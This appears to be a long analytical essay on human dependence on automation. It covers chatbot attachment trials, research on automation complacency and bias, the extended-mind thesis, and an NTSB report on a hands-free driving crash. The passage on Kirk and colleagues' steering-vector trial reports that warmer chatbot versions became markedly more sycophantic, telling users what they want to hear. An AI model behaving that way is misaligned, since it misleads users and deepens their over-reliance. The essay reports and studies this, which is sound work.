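In *The Tragedy of the Master* (2015), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh applies this to automation. People have long warned that robots will enslave us. He argues that the main problem is that we remain masters, and that automation threatens to make us "vulnerable, alienated, and automated masters". The core of the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

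1. The master hands over the work and keeps only the commands and the results.
2. People learn about things by working on them, so a master who stops working loses know-how and contact with the world.
3. The master still needs the results and can now get them only through the servant.
4. Therefore, the more completely the servant takes over the work, the more vulnerable and out of touch the master becomes.

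None of this requires the servant to have a will, since the catering firm's letters stop whether a machine translator breaks down or a human one walks out.

The first premise is often only partly true, however. Coeckelbergh gives the example of a surgeon who operates through a robot and still does much of the work. *The Tools of Their Tools*, a New Atlantis review of Nicholas Carr's book on automation, gives a more everyday example. Early spell checkers marked possible mistakes and left the writer to correct them, which taught some spelling, but autocorrect fixes them automatically and the writer learns nothing. An owner can use the same AI system either way. The catering firm could have its staff draft letters in German and have the translator mark the errors.

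The second premise seems to have an exception for owners, because somebody has to keep the machine running. Coeckelbergh considers this objection and argues that an owner who only monitors a machine is not working in the relevant sense, while one who repairs it is, and gains know-how from doing so. Luca's builder learned how to fine-tune a model, but that won't help much with being alone in the evening. If the catering firm's manager learns to maintain the translator, the firm will have somebody who understands the computer but still nobody who can write to Hamburg.

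Hegel's reversal of power needs a servant with a will. The servant in his story comes to understand his own abilities through work. A human servant could use those abilities to bargain or leave, but translation software cannot. Coeckelbergh questions the language of masters and slaves, and thinks its main value is to draw attention to relations between people, including who loses work to automation. When someone depends on a rented model, the provider gains the power that Hegel's story gives to the servant. An owner who depends on a downloaded model can be just as vulnerable, although nobody has gained power over them.

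Recognition is harder to judge. Hegel's master wanted acknowledgement from a free person but gets it from someone who has to obey. *The Master/iSlave Dialectic* argues that a technological object can take the place of the other person, and points to soldiers who name their robots and risk their lives to save them. Juchniewicz (2024) accepts that recognition can occur between people and technology but describes it as unilateral. That seems right for soldiers and robots. But people who want a companion to love them want recognition in return, and owning the companion makes this harder to get.

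Rae told O'Farrell that she had never instructed Barry to act as her boyfriend, and that "it felt more special because I never had to do any of that." One participant in *Large Language Lovers* encouraged a companion to define its own identity and hesitated to control it. Another refused to bypass their companion's restrictions because that would be "like trying to hack it". These users valued affection more when they had not told the companion to show it. An owner who can edit every instruction and retrain the weights can produce as much affection as they like, but will find it hard to forget that they produced it. On this point, Hegel's argument applies better to a companion on one's own PC than to one that a company controls.

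### Otto's notebook

Coeckelbergh treats the machine as separate from its master. The strongest reply is that a reliable aid is not separate from the person who uses it. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries and goes there too.

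We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, since the entry does for him what memory does for her. If a process would count as thinking inside the head, they see no reason not to count it as thinking outside. On this view the notebook is part of Otto's mind, so depending on it is no more a loss or a form of servitude than depending on memory.

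Some of GPT-4o's users described the model in similar terms. In a press release, the #keep4o community calls it a "cognitive bridge" for neurodivergent people and objects to treating their use of it as addiction. The objection is reasonable if the model lets someone do what they otherwise could not. A person who has never been able to organise a letter without help is closer to Otto than to the catering firm, which let an ability lapse.

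Clark and Chalmers count a useful object as part of the mind only under certain conditions. Otto's notebook qualifies because it is constantly in his life, he can consult it easily, and he automatically accepts what he reads in it. He also wrote the information there because he had accepted it earlier, although they are unsure whether this fourth condition is necessary.

A chatbot on a phone can easily meet the conditions of constancy and access, but acceptance is harder. Otto can trust his notebook without checking because he wrote it himself, whereas a chatbot writes sentences its user has never seen. Its replies meet the condition only if users accept them without checking, which means users will also accept whatever the chatbot gets wrong. The closer such a system comes to being part of the mind in Clark and Chalmers's sense, the more its user is exposed to over-reliance.

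An owner is more likely to have endorsed what is in the memory file than what is in the replies. When Rae plans a trip, her chatbot Barry suggests a route that includes the one restaurant chain where her son will eat. She supplied that fact and knows it to be true, so storing it in a chatbot differs little from writing it in a notebook. But some of the people in *Large Language Lovers* let the companion organise the records, and an owner who has never read the file can't have endorsed what is in it.

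A system that answers back could still be part of its user's extended mind. Clark and Chalmers allow that another person could be, and suggest a very interdependent couple in which one partner's beliefs play the same role for the other as the notebook does for Otto. But one partner can know which subjects the other is reliable on, and can notice when the other is guessing. A chatbot's user might learn to do this too, with enough practice at checking. The user's trust would then be justified on some subjects and not others, so only some of the system's output would count as part of the user's mind.

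Otto would not have to own his notebook to meet the conditions, and could have borrowed it from a library. But if the library could recall it without notice, or if somebody could rewrite the addresses overnight, he would be foolish to trust it as he does. Ownership therefore matters indirectly, by making an aid more dependable. It can also make an aid less constantly available. Someone whose companion runs only on a PC at home can't use it on a train, where a rented one on a phone would still be available.

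If the reply succeeds, it answers Coeckelbergh's charge of alienation much better than his charge of vulnerability. We depend completely on memory, and losing it is a disaster, as Otto's case shows. Making a system part of the mind would not make losing it any less harmful. Clark and Chalmers accept that interfering with such an aid could be as morally serious as interfering with the person. This would strengthen GPT-4o users' complaint against OpenAI, but it would also mean that the users had a great deal to lose.

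### A month without the system

A practical test of how far an owner depends on a system is whether they could stop using it for a month, and what they would lose. A family that uses its dishwasher every night could wash up by hand for a month and lose perhaps half an hour a day. Losses also include money spent on substitutes, work that goes undone or gets worse, and distress. If the fourth week is easier than the first, the owner may be recovering an ability or finding another source of what the system provided. If the problems accumulate, there was probably no good alternative.

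If the catering firm went a month without its translation system, it would have to send its German letters to an agency, which is slower and more expensive, and some buyers might go elsewhere. But the firm might discover that someone in the warehouse speaks good German, or that half the letters say the same thing and need only a template. It would not learn this by buying the system, because a month without it would cause the same disruption whether the firm owned or rented it.

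Luca's builder could switch off the PC at no expense, so the difficulty would mostly be emotional and would depend on who else they could talk to. Nobody should impose this test on someone who uses a chatbot to get through a crisis. Etienne Brisson, who runs a non-profit that documents psychological harm from AI, told O'Farrell that he opposed removing GPT-4o while its users lacked proper support, even though he believed it had contributed to his uncle's delusions. A person who wants to try could tell a friend and then start with a weekend without the system.

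Otto could not manage a month without his notebook and has no reason to try, because practice won't bring back his memory. He would do better to ask someone to copy the notebook and keep the copy in a safe place.

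## Month-long trials of attachment to chatbots

The protests over GPT-4o could not show how much a chatbot's behaviour affects people's attachment to it. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to different kinds of chatbot and following them over time.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long trial of attachment to chatbots with 2,028 British adults. The researchers themselves ran Llama 3.1, a model that Meta trained and lets people download, and decided how it would behave and when it would stop. The participants owned no part of the system and could only talk to the model or end a conversation.

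### How a steering vector works

Companies often set a chatbot's manner with written instructions, but users can talk the model out of them. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked a chatbot, halfway through a conversation, to act more like a close friend or more like a tool. Models that relied on written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale. A participant who did this would in effect have switched to another arm of the experiment, so the researchers changed the model internally.

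A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents the text as a long list of numbers. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to a layer's list while the model runs. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a message with a friendly, personal reply and an impersonal one. They adjusted the vector, but not the model's weights, until adding it at layer 31 made the friendly reply more likely and subtracting it made the impersonal reply more likely.

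The researchers then made five versions of the chatbot by varying how much of the vector they added or subtracted. With one full copy added (+1), the chatbot was very sociable and might claim feelings and experiences of its own. With one full copy subtracted (−1), it was cold and formal. The other three versions had half a copy added, half a copy subtracted, or no change. Below, "warm" means the two versions with some of the vector added, and "cold" means the two with some subtracted.

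The versions did about equally well on most standard tests, but the vector that made the chatbot warmer also made it more sycophantic, or likely to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy scores rose from 36.9% to 88.6% over a slightly wider range of doses of the vector than the trial used. Some of the trial's apparent effects of warmth may therefore come from the chatbot agreeing with users.

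### Four weeks of conversation

Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and earned £12 an hour plus bonuses. They matched the UK population in age, gender and race. Kirk and colleagues randomised which version of the chatbot each person used, the topic (the person's own emotional life, or debates about UK policy) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 1,820 were still taking part on the last day. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later, but people were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so comparisons between the groups are weaker.

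After each conversation, participants rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the chatbot was. Every Friday they also rated several statements about attachment from 0 to 100. The most important of these concerned separation distress, or sadness at losing contact with someone or something. The table shows how much higher the ratings were for the warm versions than for the cold ones over the month.

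| Measure | What participants rated | Warm minus cold, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distress | Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 |
| Perceived understanding | Feeling connected to the AI, and that it understood them and was aware of their thoughts or feelings | +10.34 |
| Reliance | Wishing they could discuss problems with it between sessions, and using its information or advice | +2.71 |
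| Self-disclosure | Feeling comfortable sharing personal thoughts with it | +2.47 |

Because participants were randomly assigned to versions, we can attribute these differences to the steering. The differences are modest, and the last two only just reached statistical significance. People were fairly comfortable confiding in any of the chatbots, with self-disclosure averaging 68 out of 100 across all versions.

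Attachment and ratings of how engaging the chatbot was both peaked at the half dose and fell at the full dose. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people recoil from a machine that displays too much emotion or claims to have lived. The team also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the median 2025 model behaved like Llama with a dose of about 0.28, and that the trend was still upwards. A company that adjusts its chatbot to suit people's tastes could therefore unintentionally end up close to the level that produces the most attachment.

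Talking about emotional topics raised reliance by 8.61 points, about three times as much as warmth did. Part of this increase comes from the questions used to measure reliance. People who have spent a week discussing their own problems have more reason to want another such conversation, or to have acted on advice, than people who have spent it arguing about government policy.

Memory made little difference to attachment, which is surprising given how much some of GPT-4o's users valued their shared history. However, even someone who attended every session talked to the chatbot for only two or three hours in total. The woman described earlier, who told a chatbot about her family for twenty minutes a day, would pass that total in her second week. People could also mistake warmth for memory. Among those whose chatbot remembered nothing, people with a warm version rated it 13 points higher for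 seeming to remember them.

### Attachment without enjoyment

In the first session, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people had tired a little of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. The feeling of being understood also declined, by 1.70 points a week on average and faster with warmer versions. But separation distress rose by 1.92 points a week across all the versions, and more steeply with warmer ones.

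Psychologists who study addiction distinguish "liking" an experience from "wanting" to repeat it. The two usually go together, as when someone enjoys a café and goes back, but a smoker may get little pleasure from cigarettes and still find it very hard to go without them.

This distinction helps to tell dependence from enjoyment. Hours of use, good ratings and sadness at the end can't show that someone is dependent, because people also keep using things they like and are sorry to lose them. Most people are sorry when a good holiday ends, but they manage well at home. If the holiday had been getting duller and they still dreaded leaving more each week, enjoyment would not explain the dread. Kirk and colleagues could look for this combination of falling enjoyment and growing distress because they followed both in the same people.

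They also consider an innocent explanation, that the pattern resembles a good marriage, in which early excitement fades while attachment deepens. They reply that people in a deepening relationship should also feel increasingly understood, whereas the participants felt less understood over time. This seems a good reply, although four weeks is early to judge any relationship.

A more serious problem is that the rise in distress came from the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. In the first three weeks, someone who felt sad on Friday could expect another conversation on Monday, but in the fourth week the same statement described a permanent loss. The last score is therefore the trial's best measure of dependence, but the upward trend is weak evidence that attachment had been building steadily. Both changes were also small. Over the month, the appeal of the warm versions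 fell by about three points out of 100, and distress across all versions rose by about six.

Kirk and colleagues also classified individuals, and found that 23.0% liked the chatbot less over time while feeling more distress at separation, a pattern they call a signal of "dependency formation". That label is too strong, because the main analysis counted even a slight upward slope in distress, and the final week would have tilted many people's slopes upwards. Comparing the versions of the chatbot is more informative, since everyone faced the same ending. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. When the warm version also discussed emotional topics and the cold one discussed politics, there was one more for every 11 people.

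At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between leaving at once and saying goodbye to the AI, which took extra time for no extra pay. The 44% who said goodbye had an average separation distress of 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who left, so answers to the question about sadness seem to predict what people do. But the share who said goodbye did not differ significantly overall between warm and cold versions, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one. Among those who did, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards.

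Saying goodbye may not always be a sign of needing comfort. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that companions also make people want to look after them, and that researchers should measure this separately. Someone who has just heard that the servers are closing might say goodbye for the AI's sake. De Freitas treats separation distress as one of four signs of attachment, along with staying close to the attachment figure, turning to it for comfort, and gaining enough security from it to get on with life. In one survey that De Freitas describes, Replika users expected to be no more disappointed at losing their companion than at losing other favourite products, but they expected to mourn it more than any other technology, though less than a pet. The single question in Kirk and colleagues' trial can't distinguish mourning from disappointment.

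Warm versions improved people's mood slightly more than cold ones straight after a conversation, but the improvement shrank over the month. The trial found no difference between warm and cold versions in emotional health, loneliness or social connection, yet people who had talked to a warm version were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.83 points. People who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 of a standard deviation. But they were no worse off than people who had only one conversation, so Kirk and colleagues suspect they missed a benefit rather than being harmed.

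### What OpenAI's trial randomised

Academic researchers working with OpenAI tested GPT-4o itself in an earlier four-week trial. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. At the end they measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use of it.

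The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. Some passages of the paper describe benefits from the expressive voice, but its abstract reports no effect, which is the safer conclusion. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot than required did worse on all four: they were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use.

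This second result, the one most likely to worry readers, is only a correlation. Fang and colleagues decided which participants would hear a voice, but they let participants choose how long to use the chatbot. Adjusting for people's scores at the start removes differences that were already there, but not the effects of anything that happened later. Someone whose partner left in the second week might be lonelier by the fourth and also talk to ChatGPT more, even if ChatGPT had no effect on their loneliness. The same caution applies to the finding that people who trusted the chatbot more were more dependent on it, because the researchers measured both at the end.

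The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people over the four weeks, but both changes might have happened without the chatbot.

The two trials are easier to reconcile than they look because they compared different ranges of warmth. Kirk and colleagues compared a model they had made cold with one they had made warm, while everyone in OpenAI's trial talked to some form of GPT-4o, which people knew for its warmth. A trial that compares a warm model with a slightly warmer one may find no difference between their users, but that wouldn't show that warmth has no effect.

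### Word games and strangers

The best evidence against the idea that people easily become attached to chatbots comes from a trial with a non-AI comparison group. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play *New York Times* word games, such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company after one and two weeks, but not after three.

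Four weeks after the trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had continued with their activity. Sixty-five people in each group replied. In the word-game group, 40 (62%) had continued after the trial and 26 were still playing, compared with 14 (22%) who had continued with Replika and 6 who were still chatting. The comparison was fair in that both activities were free and the researchers had stopped paying for either. The result counts against the idea that three weeks with a companion app will hook most people.

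The follow-up asked whether people continued, while Kirk and colleagues asked how they felt about stopping. Continued use doesn't show that word games create more dependence, because many people who do a puzzle every morning would hardly mind missing it. Someone could well be sad on the last day and never open the app again. Wordle is also a demanding comparison, because it offers one new puzzle a day and players can compare results with their friends. With about 78 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small effect on loneliness.

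Other experiments give similarly mixed results. Guingrich and Graziano describe one in which Chandra and colleagues (2025) encouraged 89 people to discuss personal matters with a chatbot every day for five weeks. The participants' attachment to the chatbot increased, but their dependency on it did not. Croes and Antheunis (2021) found that people who talked to a chatbot called Mitsuku seven times in three weeks liked it less over time and did not come to see it as a friend.

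UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a trial in which 296 first-year students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive bot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, although Sam's messages were more empathetic than the students' and chatting with it left people in a better mood than journaling did. The students with a human partner were also the most likely to continue after the trial. De Freitas objects that the paired students had briefly met face to face and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. Both could matter, as could the chance that a fellow student introduces you to other people, but such introductions are a real advantage that a chatbot can't easily match.

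Most people in these trials had not sought a companion, but *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 110 people who already used companion apps and had them talk to a generic chatbot once a week. By the third week, they had begun to see it much as they saw their own companions. The study had no comparison group of people without companions, so we can't tell how far participants were transferring feelings they already had. Still, the result suggests that a companion may be easier to replace than some GPT-4o users believed. On Emerson's account, that would make users less dependent on any one provider, but no less dependent on chatbots in general.

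### A year of companionship

Harm might take longer than a month to appear, and two studies published in 2026 followed people for about a year. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, 439 of whom responded again about twelve months later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using it. People who had used it intensively at the start were more likely to continue, but using it mainly for companionship made no significant difference to whether they continued.

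In the second survey, people who used chatbots heavily for social purposes tended to spend less time with other people and have lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as support for displacement, the idea that time with a companion chatbot replaces time with friends. The effect they propose is plausible but small. They estimate that someone one standard deviation above average in chatbot use would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower through reduced human contact.

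The study also can't show which came first. Zhang and colleagues asked about time with other people only in the second survey, alongside chatbot use and well-being. Someone whose friends had moved away might see fewer people, feel worse and then turn to Character.AI. Once the analysis accounted for initial well-being and later use, intensity of use in the first survey did not directly predict well-being a year later. The well-being scale also asks about loneliness, belonging and support from others, so people who saw more of their friends would be expected to score higher. Nearly two-thirds of the original sample never returned, and a statistical correction can only partly compensate for that.

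For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times in a year, which let them better track whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people answered at least once and 979 answered every time. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of respondents used chatbots socially, for example for conversation or advice on life decisions.

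Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next, four months later, and that those who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated by the next. The second link appeared only when they measured isolation with a single question. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, they still found that disconnected people turned to chatbots, but not that chatbots left people less connected. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use than that chatbot use leads to loneliness. Folk told 404 Media that chatbots might be "social junk food", pleasant at the time but less nourishing than people. He also warned against calling the pattern a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could be causing both the isolation and the chatbot use.

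Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that Replika users' Reddit posts showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than other groups' posts. The researchers also interviewed 18 companion users, who often said they had turned to AI during grief, loneliness or a relationship breakdown. A person's posts would have become sadder at those times even without the AI.

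The randomised trials were short, and most of their participants had no particular need for a companion. The year-long studies followed people who chose to use one, but could not control for every reason they chose it. A trial could combine the two by recruiting people who already talk to a companion every day and paying half of them, chosen at random, to stop for a month. The researchers would need to exclude anyone in crisis and offer the rest some support. They could then see whether the people who stopped spent more time with friends, and whether their distress had faded by the fourth week.

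## Operators who monitor reliable automation

People in Kirk and colleagues' trial could say how sad they were to lose a chatbot. Reliance on a machine's judgement is harder to measure by asking, because people who have stopped checking the machine may not have noticed that they stopped. In the early 1990s, psychologists began to measure this kind of reliance directly by giving people a simulated cockpit in which the automation sometimes failed.

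The operators in these experiments can override the machine at any time, but that power is of little use if they haven't noticed that anything is wrong. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, argue that over-relying on an automated system erodes a user's ability to control it meaningfully. On that view, people can lose control of a system while keeping full authority over it and the means to override it.

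### Three jobs at once

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. Each operator kept the aircraft on target and managed its fuel by hand. A computer routine monitored the engines for malfunctions, and the operator had to catch any it missed.

The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. It stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

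After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than people using one whose reliability kept changing. A good record can't fully explain this, because the constant group included people whose routine was consistently poor. Perhaps people form a view of how a machine behaves and then stop updating that view, whereas changes in reliability every ten minutes prompt them to keep checking.

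In a second experiment, engine monitoring was the only task. People detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was, so the failures were not hard to see. Boredom is also an unlikely explanation for the missed failures, since watching gauges for half an hour is surely duller than watching them while flying a plane. People missed failures when they had other work to do and a machine seemed to be taking care of the engines.

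### Missed events and wrong prompts

To learn how an automated aid affects vigilance, researchers also need to watch people do the same job without one. In *Automation*, Skitka describes such an experiment, part of a research programme she ran with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press one button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map and another whenever a gauge entered its red zone.

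Half the students had an aid that announced these events and showed which button to press. The researchers warned these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but said that the map and gauges were always right. Over the eight flights there were 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, gave no prompt for six and a wrong prompt for six.

Students with the aid made more errors of omission, missing an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students with the aid also made errors of commission, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong prompts although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

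The table shows the average number of correct responses. Students without the aid had no wrong prompts to follow, so they lost nothing on those six events.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 with no prompt | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 with a wrong prompt | 2.08 | 6.00 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students did better overall with the aid, because its correct prompts gained them about 11 correct responses and its failures lost them about six. But this comparison treats every event as equally important, and in a real cockpit some mistakes matter far more than others. If each error caused by the aid's failures had mattered twice as much as an ordinary mistake, the students would have been better off without it.

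The students followed the aid even though they didn't think it was infallible. It gave notice of 94% of events, but they estimated about 81%. They relied on it too much while underestimating its reliability, which shows why Raees and Papangelis keep trust separate from reliance. Their view of the aid's purpose seems to have mattered more, since those who said it had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. But Skitka asked them about this afterwards, so some may have been explaining mistakes they already knew about.

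### A second pair of eyes

Skitka tested whether a second pilot, like the one in an airline cockpit, would catch what the first missed. Of the 144 students in the study, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. The co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring but also had to solve multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Pairs made as many errors of both kinds as people flying alone. One possible reason, based on earlier research on group work, is that people often put in less effort when they share a task.

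The experiment also tested some simple remedies. Adding the word "Verify" to every prompt had no effect, and neither did telling students during training that they must verify the aid's instructions. Training that described errors of omission and commission and explained how to avoid them reduced the average number of wrong prompts that students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it made no difference to how many unprompted events they missed.

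This pattern makes sense because a wrong prompt is easier to check than a missing one is to notice. A wrong prompt points to a gauge, so an operator who remembers the training knows where and when to look. When the aid gives no prompt, nothing reminds the operator to look. To avoid errors of omission, the operator has to keep scanning every gauge, which is most of the work the aid was meant to save.

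Even the best-trained group followed more than 40% of the wrong prompts. This is discouraging for anyone relying on human oversight to make an automated system safe, because neither adding a second person nor telling operators to check worked, and those are probably the two most obvious safeguards.

### How attention drifts away

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually studied separately. They proposed a single model to explain both, in which attention plays the central role.

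In their model, three kinds of factor affect how people divide their attention. The first is the situation, above all how many tasks compete for attention. Complacency appears when people have manual work to do alongside the automated task, as in the 1993 experiment. The second is the automation, including how reliable it is and whether its reliability changes. The third is the person, since some people are more willing than others to leave a machine unmonitored.

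These factors lead people to check less, and the machine's good record then leads them to check even less. Suppose the manager of the catering firm reads every translated safety leaflet for six months and finds nothing wrong. She begins to skim them, and then to read only one in five. Each leaflet that goes out without a complaint seems to confirm that she was right to read less. But she is now less likely to find a mistake that would make her read carefully again. After a year she may believe that the translator has never made an error, when she only knows that she hasn't seen one.

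Parasuraman and Manzey report that simple practice does not eliminate complacency, and the loop helps to explain why. Practice usually improves a skill because people find out when they have made a mistake. But an operator can practise with a reliable machine for weeks and learn mainly that nothing goes wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey also found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices, and automation bias in both teams and individuals.

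Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, describes an experiment by Riley in which people had to sort characters into letters and numbers while correcting the position of a marker on a screen. They could hand the sorting over to an automated system whenever they liked. When the system began to fail, a third of the pilots who took part kept using it throughout the failure period. Their experience with real aircraft evidently didn't prevent this, though it may not have been very relevant to the sorting task.

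Reports from real flights also suggest that competing tasks interfere with monitoring. Gawron describes an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 incidents reported to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System between 1986 and 1992, in which crews or controllers had lost track of what was going on. The most common problem was that they failed to monitor available information, most often because another task distracted them. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, less common reason. The two reasons are hard to separate in practice, since a pilot may feel free to attend to something else because the autopilot is on.

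Evidence about the third factor, the operator's own character, is weaker. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed a 20-item questionnaire to measure people's potential for complacency, including a statement about cash machines saving time. In a later study of 40 students, also described by Gawron, those who scored above the median were worse at spotting an automated system's failures, but they were also worse at the tracking task, which they did by hand. Questionnaire scores were closely correlated with a measure of everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs (r = 0.71). The questionnaire may therefore measure general absent-mindedness rather than a particular inclination to leave things to machines.

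Parasuraman and Manzey conclude in their review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, whereas Skitka found in experiments that one kind of training reduced it. Both can be right, because many errors remained after the training. A firm that trains its staff about automation bias will probably get fewer errors, but it would be unwise to plan for none.

### How much checking is enough

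A missed failure is not enough to show that an operator was complacent. Attention is limited, and a person who checks a reliable machine as often as an unreliable one wastes some of it. An operator who looks at the engine gauges less often because the automation rarely fails may be making the right decision, even if a failure occasionally gets through. To call an operator complacent, we need to know how much checking would have been best.

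A simple calculation shows what such a standard involves. Let *p* be the chance that the machine has made a mistake, *L* the loss that a check would prevent if it has, and *c* the cost of checking, including whatever else the person could have done with the time. A check is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose one translated leaflet in 100 contains a serious error, and that reprinting it costs the catering firm £2,000. The expected loss is £20 per leaflet. If reading a leaflet takes £5 of the manager's time, she should read them all. If the translator improves until only one leaflet in 1,000 has such an error, the expected loss falls to £2 and she should stop. She would then be making the best use of her time, though an observer who saw her approve leaflets unread might call her complacent. If an error could injure a cook, the loss it caused, *L*, would be far larger and she should go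 on reading.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this kind of reasoning to a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. Its authors worked out how an ideal operator would divide attention between the displays, and assigned a penalty to departures from that ideal. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to data from earlier experiments, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored it less efficiently, but improved over time. They argue that this improvement does not fit the view that complacency caused the poor performance.

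If people with reliable automation were further from the ideal, they weren't simply making the best use of their attention, as the objection suggests they were. But the feedback loop in Parasuraman and Manzey's model predicts that monitoring should get worse as a machine builds up a good record, and here it got better. People may have been learning the simulation as a whole, and this may have outweighed any growing neglect of the engines. It is hard to tell without following the same people for much longer.

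Skitka's comparison group is better evidence against the objection. Students without the aid had the same joystick, map and gauges, and they caught 97% of the six events for which the aid gave the other group no prompt. So a person could do the manual work and still have enough attention left for the gauges. If students with the aid had sensibly moved their attention elsewhere, we would expect them to have done better at another task, most likely tracking, which ran continuously. They were no better at it. They did respond correctly to more of the events that the aid announced, but they could have done that and watched the gauges too.

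Following the wrong prompts is even harder to defend as a good use of attention. A student who saw a message about a gauge could check it by looking at a gauge they knew to be accurate on another part of the same screen, so *c* in the calculation was tiny.

However, *L* was also tiny. The students were taking part for course credit, and their mistakes harmed nobody. Someone who wanted to get through an hour of simulated flying with as little effort as possible might reasonably have followed the aid every time. The experiments show that people with an aid check less and so miss errors they would otherwise have caught, but not that they would be as careless with more at stake.

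The objection also overlooks that the manager can use the calculation only if she knows *p*, which she learns by reading leaflets. If the firm's provider replaces the model with a worse one, her old estimate is useless, and she can find out only by checking. A perfectly rational person would therefore still inspect a sample of a reliable machine's work, even when its record gives no reason to. Chatbot users have the same problem with answers they can't easily verify.

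### A crash in San Antonio

On the night of 24 February 2024, a man driving home to Houston in a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), reconstructs what the Ford and its driver did in the final seconds before the crash.

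The driver had bought the car new, and it came with a three-year subscription to BlueCruise, Ford's system for hands-free driving on certain roads. BlueCruise steers and controls the car's speed, while the driver has to watch the road and take over if necessary. He could have braked or steered at any moment, but he did neither before the car hit the Honda at 74.7 mph.

Above 65 mph, BlueCruise was not going to save the driver, because Ford had designed its cruise control not to slow down at that speed for vehicles that the sensors had never detected moving. At long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers whoever is behind. The owner's manual told drivers to watch the road but didn't specifically mention this limitation. A separate emergency braking system was on but did not respond either.

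A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes, and the car sounds an alert if he looks away from the road for too long. It did so 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before the crash. The second alert means he had been looking away for at least five seconds, so his eyes had been off the road since at least 13 seconds before the crash. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda came into view about 12 seconds before the crash, so he was looking away when it appeared.

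In the last five seconds, the driver looked mostly at the car's central screen, which was giving him directions to a charging station. He looked at the screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1 and finally the road for 0.2. He told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention.

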